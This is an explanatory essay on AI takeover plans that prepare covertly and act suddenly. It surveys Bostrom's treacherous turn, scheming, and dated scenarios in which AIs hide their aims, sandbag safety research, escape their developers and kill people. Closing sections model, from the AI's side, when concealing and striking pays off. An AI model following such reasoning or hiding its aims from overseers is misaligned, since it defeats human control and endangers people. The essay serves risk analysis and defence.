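# Slow covert preparation and sudden action in AI takeover plans

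## What does it mean to prepare slowly and act fast?

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize enough power that humans can no longer correct or remove them. Most writing on the subject concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes the risk as coming from an AI that is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. If a misaligned system lacks that power, its developer can withdraw it like any other faulty product.

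*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by who or what is mainly responsible for the harm. In misuse, a person deliberately does harm with a system that may work exactly as designed, while in misalignment the system itself causes the harm even though the people around it meant well. A third category, systemic risk, arises from the way many AI systems fit into an economy or a state, and no single actor intends it.

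Three routes to power recur in takeover scenarios. The first is persuasion and human allies. For example, an AI adviser might convince a company's board to let it run hiring, payments and the security desk. The second is cyberattack. The AI might hack into a data centre and run copies of itself there, where its developer cannot switch them off. The third is weapons, such as a fleet of armed drones under the AI's control.

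A plan along any of these routes can have a long preparation and a short final step. During the preparation, which may last months or years, the AI gathers influence, allies, access or materials without disclosing its aim. In the final step it acts openly, and this may take only days or hours.

### Bostrom's four phases

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more capable than people. Its sixth chapter describes a takeover in four phases, which *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises as follows:

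1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can help to improve its own design. It becomes steadily more useful at this.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The seed AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities grow explosively.
3. **Covert preparation.** The AI forms a robust long-term plan, behaves as its developers would like, and escapes their control if it needs to.
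4. **Overt implementation.** The AI carries out the plan in the open, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition.

The pre-criticality and recursive self-improvement phases explain where the AI's ability comes from. The change of tempo comes between the covert preparation and overt implementation phases. While the AI prepares, it can plan well but could still lose an open contest, because its developers can shut it down or retrain it. Good behaviour keeps it running, but it has to pass over any action that would look suspicious. Once the AI can win against people who know what it is doing, it gains nothing from this restraint. The timing of its move into the open therefore depends on the balance of power. The phases have a set order but no set length.

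*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, distinguishes two thresholds that this account treats as one. An agent crosses one when taking what it wants by force becomes a better option than trading and cooperating. It crosses the other when it can resist its operators' attempts to shut it down or change its goals. An AI might well cross these at different times. A system with copies on machines its developer cannot reach could survive a shutdown order long before it could defeat anyone, and it would then still have reason to hide from everybody else.

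"Treacherous turn" is Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well while weak and turns on humans once it is strong enough. In his example, driverless cars crash less as their software improves and military robots hit fewer bystanders, so people infer that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sealed environment, find it cooperative, and release it. Each of these observations is accurate, but a well-aligned AI and a weak misaligned one would both have cooperated, so the researchers could not tell from the tests which one they had.

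*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the narrower term "schemer" for an AI that performs well in training specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, given a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat better than human. He also sees reasons for comfort, including that scheming requires extra reasoning, which might reduce a model's performance in training.

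One AI could prepare for a treacherous turn that a later AI carries out. Bostrom, who warns against reading the idea of a treacherous turn too narrowly, describes an AI that does not mind being shut down because it expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals. Such an AI might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure trust the next system more.

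In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in power. He suggests that a supercomputer may stand to a human as an elephant stands to a mouse. This is a serious objection to the whole sequence, because Bostrom's scenario relies on what he calls superpowers, abilities that substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. They include social manipulation, hacking and technology research that yields military force, which roughly match the three routes. The objection is stronger against overt implementation than against covert preparation. An AI that is cleverer than people but not overwhelmingly stronger may never be able to drop the pretence, and until it could, it would need human allies and access even more.

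### Three time patterns

Many writers divide AI catastrophes into sudden and gradual ones. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the sudden kind "decisive", meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Because the label describes only how the catastrophe ends, it covers both an AI that strikes the day after it becomes powerful and one that first spends ten years making itself indispensable. Defenders have very different chances in these two cases, so it helps to distinguish three patterns.

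In a takeover that is fast throughout, the AI improves so quickly that it doesn't need to prepare for long. It may still prepare covertly, but only for days or less. Defenders have little to observe before the end, so their protections must already be in place.

A loss of control can also be gradual throughout. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could permanently lose influence over their own societies "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. They start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. If AI does the work more cheaply, workers stop earning wages, and firms that insist on human decisions lose to firms that do not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has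 less reason to represent its citizens. Each change also makes the others harder to resist, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on influencing law and public opinion.

In this account, boards, voters and ministries openly hand influence to AI systems for reasons that look sensible at the time. Nobody has to hide anything, and there is no final step.

Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" risk is harder to classify because it builds slowly and ends suddenly. On her hypothesis, many smaller AI-related harms weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Her illustration is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and eroded rights. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, markets crash, unrest spreads and regional conflicts grow into wars. Somebody may have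 planned the attack, but the years of damage that made it fatal were not anyone's preparation for it. Accumulative risk therefore belongs with the gradual pattern, and a sudden ending is not enough to show that someone prepared it.

In a plan to prepare slowly and act fast, an AI gradually gathers the means to take over, then uses them suddenly. Yampolskiy describes a pure version in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*. In it, an AI becomes embedded in telecommunications, energy grids, finance, healthcare and supply chains, and builds trust until people depend on it for essential decisions. It makes no hostile move for years or even decades. By the time it does, he argues, human resistance would be negligible. Published stories such as AI 2027 attach dates to similar outlines.

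Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of the gradual pattern by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues for including only the kind of feedback that makes things worse. He objects that their societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real ones organise, fight and change course. He expects that the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden social break, which he calls a "social singularity". This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that the pressures on one institution spill over into the next. Still, they assume that the resistance loses, and Jedlička is right that this needs more support than they give it. His point also matters for the slow-then-fast pattern, because if visible growth in AI power provokes resistance, an AI with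 a plan has a strong reason to make its growth look like ordinary commercial success.

### Influence that came before the plan

That resemblance makes some cases hard to classify. Suppose a city buys an AI system to schedule its buses. The system does well, and over six years the council votes to give it control of the maintenance budget, then procurement, then the emergency services' staff rosters. Every vote is public and lawful. In the seventh year the council decides to replace the system, and the system uses its control of budgets and rosters to make replacement impossible. It is unclear from these events whether the six years of good service were preparation.

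If the system aimed at control from the start, the six years were covert preparation, even though it took each step openly, because it did not disclose its aim. If it had no such aim until the seventh year, it had nothing to disclose, and the six years were only a period in which an institution came to rely on a useful tool.

One of Bostrom's examples divides the same way. He imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do this only by being helpful, so it answers questions well and makes money. Then it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. If nobody can stop it by then, it acts at once, without any covert preparation. If people can still stop it, it may conceal the idea until they no longer can. In that version, covert preparation starts only when the AI discovers the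 idea, however long it had been gaining trust before. Bostrom calls both versions a treacherous turn.

The AI's power and its plan may therefore have started developing at different times, and an observer who sees only the AI's conduct may be unable to tell whether they did. The difference matters for the choice of safeguards. A perfect test of motives, applied to the bus system in its third year, would catch a hidden aim if there was one, but would correctly find nothing if the aim had not yet formed. A rule that no single system may control both budgets and emergency rosters would protect the city in either case. Preparation can also lack a precise starting date, as when a system with a general tendency to keep whatever control it is given gradually develops a plan.

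### The point of no return

A more ordinary crime shows when such a plan can be stopped. A bookkeeper joins a small building firm intending to empty its bank account. She works well for three years, and the owner gives her more and more to do. On Monday 3 March she asks the bank to stop requiring two signatures on large payments, and the bank emails the owner about the change the same day. At four o'clock on Friday 14 March she orders a transfer of the whole balance. The money leaves the country at five, after which no one can recall it. The owner finds the account empty on Monday morning.

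The point of no return is the moment after which defenders cannot stop the plan, whether or not they know about it. The firm reached it at five o'clock on that Friday, and nobody noticed. Warning time runs from the first detectable sign to the point of no return. If the notice was the first sign, the firm had eleven days of warning.

Reaction time is the time defenders need to recognise a sign, decide what to do and act effectively. Suppose the owner reads the bank's messages on Fridays, so he sees the notice on 7 March. He calls the bank on Monday, and the bank restores the rule on Wednesday 12 March. The reaction time is nine days, and the firm keeps its money with two days to spare. If he skips that Friday, he sees the notice on the day of the theft, calls the following Monday, and is too late.

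Neither result would have changed if the transfer had taken one second instead of one hour. The transfer's duration matters only if the bank sends no notice and nothing earlier exposes the bookkeeper. The transfer order is then the first detectable sign, and the warning time falls from eleven days to one hour.

For an AI takeover, the point of no return may be much harder to locate. In Yampolskiy's scenario, it could come years before the AI openly seizes power, when people come to depend on the AI too heavily to do without it. Kasirzadeh wants monitoring that would show when a society is nearing a critical threshold, but she lists how to identify such early warning signals as an open question.

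Calling a route to power fast or slow is ambiguous, because a plan may take years and people may remember it mainly for its last hour. Similarly, most people at the building firm would probably say the theft took an hour, but the bookkeeper would say it took three years.

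## What do published AI takeover scenarios say about timing?

Later writers have given Bostrom's phases specific lengths by writing takeover stories with dates. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it builds increasingly capable systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5. The story then splits into a "slowdown" ending, in which the company switches to a safer way of building AI and keeps control, and a "race" ending, in which it continues as before and loses control.

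### The race ending of AI 2027

In AI 2027, the company OpenBrain has an AI by September 2027, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at tasks much more reliably than honesty, and it develops the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, regardless of what OpenBrain wants. Agent-4 does not try to escape. OpenBrain trusts it with more every month, including the design of its successor, and Agent-4 intends to make that successor loyal to itself.

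OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been deliberately doing that work badly. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. In October, someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind, and a joint committee of company and government members votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

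In AI 2027, an AI called Agent-5 arrives in November 2027. By December it is advising members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders, and it could plausibly launch an open coup. It holds back because humans could still "pull the plug". Instead it gives useful advice, trades favours and makes sure that nobody sees a reason to slow down. AI 2027 notes that the story would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. The scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

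The attack comes two and a half years later. In 2028 the United States and China, each on the advice of its own AI, set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries end their arms race by replacing both national AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which inherits the aims of its misaligned predecessors. Consensus-1 "waits unusually long", because its success becomes more certain as it gains power, and people trust it more with each week that passes without incident. In mid-2030 it finds that the remaining humans are in the way of its factories, and it uses biological weapons. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

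The attack is short and the preparation lasts almost three years, but defenders have only about three months to respond to the warning, from the safety team's findings in September to the end of December. Acting in 2028 or 2029 would have been too late, even though the attack was still well in the future. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland, who co-wrote the story, puts the point of no return in late 2027.

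Lifland dates the completed takeover to the end of 2027, before the attack. The authors are also less sure of the attack than of the loss of control. Lifland thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. The story's point of no return would be the same if Consensus-1 left people alone.

The defenders were not too slow either. The committee voted about two months before the deadline, and the opposite vote might have been enough to prevent the takeover. The committee's members had ambiguous evidence and a strong reason to hope it was wrong.

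### Shorter and longer preparations

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a much faster takeover. The AI, U3, hides its aims while its developer makes it more capable. In March 2026, when it no longer fears being caught, it secretly takes control of the developer's data centres. Foreign intelligence services obtain copies of it, and one copy gets onto the open internet, where it earns money and rents more computers. U3 also founds biotechnology start-ups, whose staff believe they are working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Meanwhile, it feeds false intelligence to the United States and China until they go to war with each other. Two weeks into the war, it releases several engineered diseases. Clymer's dates conflict, as he starts the war in July 2026 but puts the outbreak in June. On either date, the outbreak comes only three or four months after U3 takes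 control of the data centres.

The final step in Clymer's scenario takes longer than the one in *AI 2027*. Within a month of the outbreak, most remote workers have stopped working and hospitals are running out of room. U3 then reveals itself and offers vaccines to governments that surrender. Russia accepts, while the United States and China keep fighting with what they have left after their war with each other. By January 2027, only 3% of the world's population is alive. The open phase lasts about half a year and is a real war, which U3 at first seems to be losing. Clymer nevertheless places humanity's defeat in early 2026, before any of the fighting. Lifland similarly places it at the end of 2027.

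Concealment starts even sooner in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes by AI in Context, which made a video version, quotes the relevant passages. The developer of Sable, the book's fictional AI, runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 processors to work on mathematical problems. Sable reasons in strings of numbers, and if each string counted as one English word, a human would need fourteen thousand years to think the same thoughts. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, but chooses not to because a proof would attract too much attention.

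*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a critical review of the book, outlines the rest. Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. The pandemic lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. Sable improves itself into a superintelligence, which the book defines as an AI smarter than humanity collectively, only after starting the pandemic. It then invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

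Sable therefore kills many people with a pandemic while it is still hiding, as part of its preparation. In *AI 2027*, the mass killing is the final step. A defender who expected an AI to stay harmless until it acted openly would be wrong about Sable.

Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares call this version of the story "especially slow and comprehensible" in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain that if the developer had simply told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, the story would have skipped from its opening to superintelligence.

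MIRI's short, undated note *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* gives no timeline for a takeover by artificial superintelligence (ASI). MIRI expects the AI to act covertly until it is confident that a first strike would succeed. Any visible action before then would probably be meant to cause chaos or distract important people. How long the AI prepares therefore depends on how quickly it becomes confident, which MIRI thinks could be extremely fast.

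Yampolskiy argues that a takeover could be very slow. Because an AI doesn't age, it can plan over periods that humans barely consider, and it could shift policy advice, budgets and international institutions a little at a time over decades. He accepts that a quick takeover is plausible, but thinks that people who concentrate on it overlook the advantage of not ageing.

| Scenario | Length of preparation | What the AI gathers | Who helps unknowingly | What triggers the final step | Final step and its length | Routes |
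|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | Almost three years | Trust, official posts, robots, factories | Developer, officials, factory workers | Humans are in the way and no longer useful | Biological attack; most deaths within hours | Persuasion, then weapons |
| Clymer | Three or four months after U3 takes the data centres | Computers, money, laboratories, hidden bases | Laboratory staff, spies, two governments | Weapons are ready and the great powers are at war | Pandemic and open war; about half a year | All three |
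| Sable | Years, counting the pandemic | A stolen copy of itself, laboratory access | Developer, companies that adopt Sable | Sable becomes superintelligent | Self-copying factories spread over the Earth | Cyberattack and weapons |
| MIRI | Until a first strike looks certain; possibly very short | Hardware, scientific knowledge, infrastructure | People it pays for small tasks | Confidence in success | First strike; possibly very fast | Persuasion and weapons |
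| Yampolskiy | Years or decades | Trust, resources, human dependence | Everyone who relies on it | Preparation is complete | Open dominance, against negligible resistance | Mainly persuasion |

In all five scenarios, people help with the preparation because they want ordinary things, such as a cure, a salary, good advice or a lead over a rival. The AI rarely has to persuade anyone to do something that looks wrong. It also stays hidden for as long as humans could defeat it, as in Bostrom's account.

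### How long the AI needs people

The scenarios differ most over whether an AI must be able to live without humans before it attacks them. In *AI 2027*, it must. The first robot factories need human builders, whom the AI, Agent-5, instructs through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Those factories make robots, the robots build more factories, and after two years the AI can run an economy alone. Lifland says the AI delays its attack mainly because it wants to be really sure that it has a self-sufficient base, and it loses little by waiting.

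He also concedes that this is "a bit of a weird combination". The AI is confident from the end of 2027 that humans will not take back control, but it still depends on them. If it needs millions of builders in 2028, those builders have some power over it, because a general strike in the economic zones would hurt it badly. Calling December 2027 the point of no return assumes that people would never use this power, because they trust the AI or because their governments do. Someone who doubts that assumption could reasonably put the point of no return a year or more later, when robots can do the building.

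In Clymer's scenario, the AI, U3, attacks about five years before it can do without people. It picks out criminal groups and cult leaders in advance, protects them from the diseases and puts them to work in its hidden bases under constant surveillance. Robots don't outnumber human labourers until 2031. So U3 needs some humans for years, but not a working society, and it can choose people who have nowhere else to go.

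One commenter under the story objects that the surviving 3% of humanity could not keep the necessary industry running. The objection is a good one, since factories depend on long supply chains and on specialists, most of whom U3 has killed. In Clymer's story, U3 deals with this by stocking its bases beforehand and starting again from simple products such as radios and cameras. It is unclear whether a modern chip industry could be rebuilt from there in a few years. Lifland, who remembers the story only roughly, thinks this kind of strategy is possible but harder than staying inside the company and gaining power as it grows.

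MIRI expects the AI to need people only briefly, because companies have economic reasons to hand infrastructure over to AI anyway, and the AI could pay or manipulate people to build whatever is missing. The argument relies heavily on biology. Algae are in effect solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day, so physics allows machinery that grows far faster than ours. But it doesn't follow that an AI could design such machinery quickly. Kraus thinks that inventing microscopic self-replicating factories might be very hard, especially for an AI that is only moderately better than people. If he is right, the AI would depend on humans for years, and it would have to either wait a long time, as Consensus-1 does, or start a war early, as U3 does.

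### Warnings that come to nothing

In all three full stories, the AI leaves traces and people find some of them, but the discoveries don't lead to action, which affects how much time defenders have. In *AI 2027*, the safety team is right but loses the vote. In Clymer's story, a whistleblower prompts a newspaper headline in late 2025, months before U3 takes the data centres. A rival company's AI later accuses U3 of being misaligned, but officials dismiss the accusation because companies that are behind have every reason to call the leader reckless. In the Sable story, intelligence agencies detect advanced cyberattacks but blame human hackers.

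Kraus finds the world's lack of caution the least believable part of the book. Sable's developer does no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt the system just as uncritically, and governments have no meaningful AI regulation, even though the AI can already solve the hardest problems in mathematics. Kraus objects that the rest of the world would keep changing while AI improved. By the time anyone could build Sable, people would have lived through job losses, AI-assisted scams and perhaps attacks, and might be much more suspicious of AI.

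His criticism is less damaging to *AI 2027*, where the public is hostile to AI, Congress issues subpoenas and the government takes part in running the company. Fear of China outweighs people's suspicion of AI in this scenario, so another month of warning would do little for defenders, though they might benefit a lot from clearer evidence or a less urgent race.

### What a scenario can show

Writing a scenario forces its author to say where the AI gets its computers, who builds its factories and why nobody stops it, and readers can see when an answer is missing. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people. A scenario that holds up under this scrutiny shows that its parts can fit together. MIRI likewise says that scenarios can serve as proofs of concept and set rough lower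 limits on what an AI might do, but that trying to predict the details is "a relatively doomed venture".

Clymer interrupts his story halfway through to warn that his guesses are "probably wildly off". He says he is 22, has not studied biology seriously since high school, and is trying to plan a war for something far smarter than himself. He calls the story his worst nightmare and expects AI progress to be slower than he depicts.

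A story's internal consistency is weak evidence that it will happen, because every added detail makes the story less probable. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones did. The whole story then has a probability of about 33% (0.8⁵), even though each step seems likely on its own. Many steps in the published stories are less likely than 80%. Lifland gives perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular kind of goal that the AI has in AI 2027.

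Lifland also describes the opposite mistake, which is to make a timeline too calm by writing down only the likeliest outcome for each month. A wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month would never appear in such a timeline, although it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. He thinks he and his co-authors probably included too few surprises.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the argument from detail in *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that any exact path is likely to be wrong, but argue that if almost every path leads to the same end, the end is predictable even when the path is not. They think ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, and they rest their case on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the Sable story.

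The logic is sound, but extra stories add little if they would fail for the same reasons, and the existing ones mostly would. The AIs in AI 2027, in Clymer's story and in the Sable story all have to hide their aims from the company that built them, so a reliable method of exposing hidden aims would stop all three. Kraus lists other obstacles that would hinder more than one of them, such as better security for the models, stricter laboratories, and cheap AI monitors that read everything a more capable system writes. The writers are not independent of each other either, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate conclusions would be. Clymer thanks two AI 2027 co-authors for conversations that inspired his story, and Sable's creators work at the institute that published the MIRI note.

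Kraus thinks it is too early for sceptics to say they have been proved right, and he does not conclude that a takeover is unlikely. He considers it an open question how hard such systems would be to control, how likely they would be to win, and what will happen before they exist.

The durations in these scenarios are among their least reliable details. Asked why a superintelligence would wait two years, Lifland answers that he and his AI 2027 colleagues did not think much about exact timing. They also seldom moved the main dates, because doing so would have meant a lot of rewriting. Yudkowsky and Soares slowed Sable down partly because readers find a very fast story less plausible. Clymer's few months and AI 2027's three years are therefore not competing estimates of the same quantity. The order of events deserves more weight, because Clymer and the AI 2027 team had to reason about it. In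 both scenarios, humans lose the ability to stop the AI and find out only later.

### The revised forecasts

The forecasts behind AI 2027 have changed several times, but the changes concern when AI will become powerful enough to attempt a takeover, not how long it would then prepare. At publication, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Lifland reports that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, then had a median of 2028 for AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work, and later moved it to about 2030.

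Forecasts moved to earlier dates again in 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the world was moving at roughly 70–90% of the speed in AI 2027. They said their dates assume the fastest technically feasible progress, with no government slowing it down.

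The largest shift came in November. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Using those figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

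Outsiders cannot properly check the evidence for this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important data from their report as commercially sensitive. METR's range was also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than AI 2027 implies. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which benchmark tasks leave out. Taking over a country would presumably be even messier than these research tasks.

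## Why would an AI wait, and when would waiting stop paying?

The AIs in published takeover scenarios prepare for anything from a few months to several decades, and the stories give little reason to prefer one length to another. Intelligence services have long faced a similar choice with double agents. A service that has turned an enemy spy can use him to plant one big lie. The enemy will probably stop trusting him afterwards, so it makes sense to save him for an important occasion. But if the service waits too long, the enemy may find him out first.

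In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod treated double agents, broken codes, spies and new weapons as cases of the same problem, because using any of them for a surprise risks revealing it. In his model, the best policy is to use the resource only when the stakes reach a certain threshold. He illustrates this with a dice game in which the player has to pay while waiting for a good roll. On average, accepting any roll earns $7, accepting only a three or more earns $8.25, and holding out for a six loses $3.

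For a misaligned AI, the resource is the trust and access people have given it. An open takeover attempt would use these up whether or not it succeeded.

### A model of when to use a secret resource

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, developed the idea for secret ways into a target's computers. Their model has five quantities:

- **Stealth (S)** is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner uses it now.
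- **Persistence (P)** is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does not use it now.
- **The threshold (T)** is the lowest level of stakes at which the owner will use it.
- **The average gain, G(T),** is the average size of the stakes on the occasions that reach the threshold.
- **The discount factor (w)** is the value today of a gain of 1 next year. Axelrod and Iliev use 0.9.

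The owner knows this year's stakes, s, but knows only the odds for later years. Let V be the value of having the resource. With probability Pr(s ≥ T), this year's stakes reach the threshold. The owner then gains G(T) on average and has a chance S of keeping the resource, which is worth wSV. If the stakes are too low, the owner gains nothing this year but has a chance P of keeping the resource, which is worth wPV. Therefore:

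V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

Solving for V gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, with P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. An owner who acts only on a four or higher does so in half of all years and gains 5 on average each time, so V is 2.5/0.46, or 5.43. An owner who also acts on a three does so in two-thirds of years and gains 4.5 on average, so V is 3/0.52, or 5.77, the highest value for any threshold. Waiting for a six yields only 2.94, because half the time the resource stops working before a six comes up.

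The same result follows from comparing a gain today with the resulting loss in expected future value. Using the resource lowers its chance of surviving the year from P to S, so the owner loses w(P − S)V in expectation. In the example this loss is about 2.1, so a gain of two is slightly too small to justify using the resource, and a gain of three is large enough.

Axelrod and Iliev conclude that waiting is better when a resource is unlikely to remain usable after it is used (low stealth), when it is likely to remain usable if held back (high persistence), and when a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest. If the stakes never change, waiting gains nothing, so a criminal with stolen credit card numbers should use them at once.

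Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The worm had low persistence, because it relied on four unknown software flaws and repairing just one might have spoiled it. It also had high stealth, running for 17 months before anyone detected it. In the model, both properties favour early use, and the worm's makers apparently did use it early. This is only weak support for the model, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the worm's persistence and the stakes after the event.

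China's halt of rare earth exports in 2010 may show that even a well-informed state with a strong reason to wait can act too soon. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics makers need. China supplied 97% of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China, so the same threat would not work as well again. In their manuscript of *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev argue that China would have done better to save this power for a much more important dispute, though they admit that second-guessing a government is always problematic.

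They also warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what happens when stakes are low or moderate, since an attacker may be saving its best resources. The same warning applies when the attacker might be an AI planning a treacherous turn.

### When there is only one attempt

An AI that tries to take over openly and fails will probably not get another chance. That corresponds to a stealth of zero. Putting S = 0 into the same die example gives these results:

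| Persistence | Best threshold | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.60 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.95 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.58 |

If an AI has only an even chance of lasting another year, it should take almost any opening. If it is certain to last, it should wait for a roll of five or six, which takes three years on average. It shouldn't hold out for a six, because it values later gains less than earlier ones.

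Waiting becomes more attractive if the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6. At a persistence of 0.8, the best threshold rises from a three to a five. The doubling stakes are probably closer to an ambitious AI's situation, since control over the world's future is presumably worth far more to it than control over one company.

An AI also has less reason to wait when openings are rare. Axelrod points out that if the risk of losing a resource builds up each year, an owner in peacetime runs a lot of risk between important events, and so has more reason to use the resource on something minor. Similarly, an AI that gets a serious opening once every two years must survive another two years each time it passes one up. With a yearly persistence of 0.8, its chance of lasting until the next opening is only 64%.

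Axelrod also suggests designing treaties so that each stage matters about as much as the others, as in a staged withdrawal of troops. Neither side then reaches a moment when cheating is unusually tempting. Granting an AI system authority in small, equal steps wouldn't work as well, because authority accumulates. After ten grants the system holds all ten, and betrayal is more tempting than it was after the first. The earlier grants would have to expire for the stakes to stay level.

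### When preparation improves the odds

In both of Axelrod's models, the stakes do not depend on what the owner does. But an AI that gathers allies and access improves its own opportunities. The following model adds this effect, using invented numbers for illustration only.

Suppose an attempt made after t years of preparation would succeed with probability p(t) = 1 − e^(−gt), where g measures how fast the AI prepares. If g is 0.5, the chance is 39% after one year, 63% after two and 92% after five. The chance rises fastest at the start. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* uses the same curve for an intruder who gradually learns which machines on a network are real and which are decoys.

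While it waits, the AI might lose its opportunity to act. People might discover the plan, retrain the AI so that it no longer wants to carry it out, or replace the AI with another system. If the combined hazard rate of these three events is a constant λ per year, the probability that the AI still has its opportunity after t years is e^(−λt). With λ = 0.1, the AI has about a 10% chance of losing its opportunity in the first year, and with λ = 0.5, about 39%.

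To take over, the AI must both survive until its attempt and then succeed, which has the probability e^(−λt) × (1 − e^(−gt)). Waiting a little longer helps as long as the chance of success grows by a larger percentage than the chance of survival shrinks. If p' is the rate at which p grows, this means that p'/p is greater than λ. For this curve p'/p equals g/(e^(gt) − 1), so waiting stops paying at

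t = ln(1 + g/λ)/g

The table shows the results for g = 0.5, rounded to whole percentages.

| Yearly hazard λ | Best time to act | Plan ends before any attempt | Attempt fails | Attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.5 years | 12% | 3% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 years | 30% | 12% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.8 years | 56% | 30% | 15% |

Raising the hazard from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the AI's overall chance of success from 58% to 25%. It also brings the attempt forward by more than two years and doubles the chance of a failed attempt. More vigilant defenders should therefore expect more open attempts, at least for a while, but these wouldn't mean that vigilance is making a takeover more likely. A failed attempt could still do great harm, and losing two years may matter a lot if defenders had planned to use them to improve their protections.

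Axelrod and Iliev find a similar effect in the market for unknown software flaws. When more people search for flaws, the owner of any one flaw is more likely to lose it, so the best threshold for using it falls and the owner uses it sooner.

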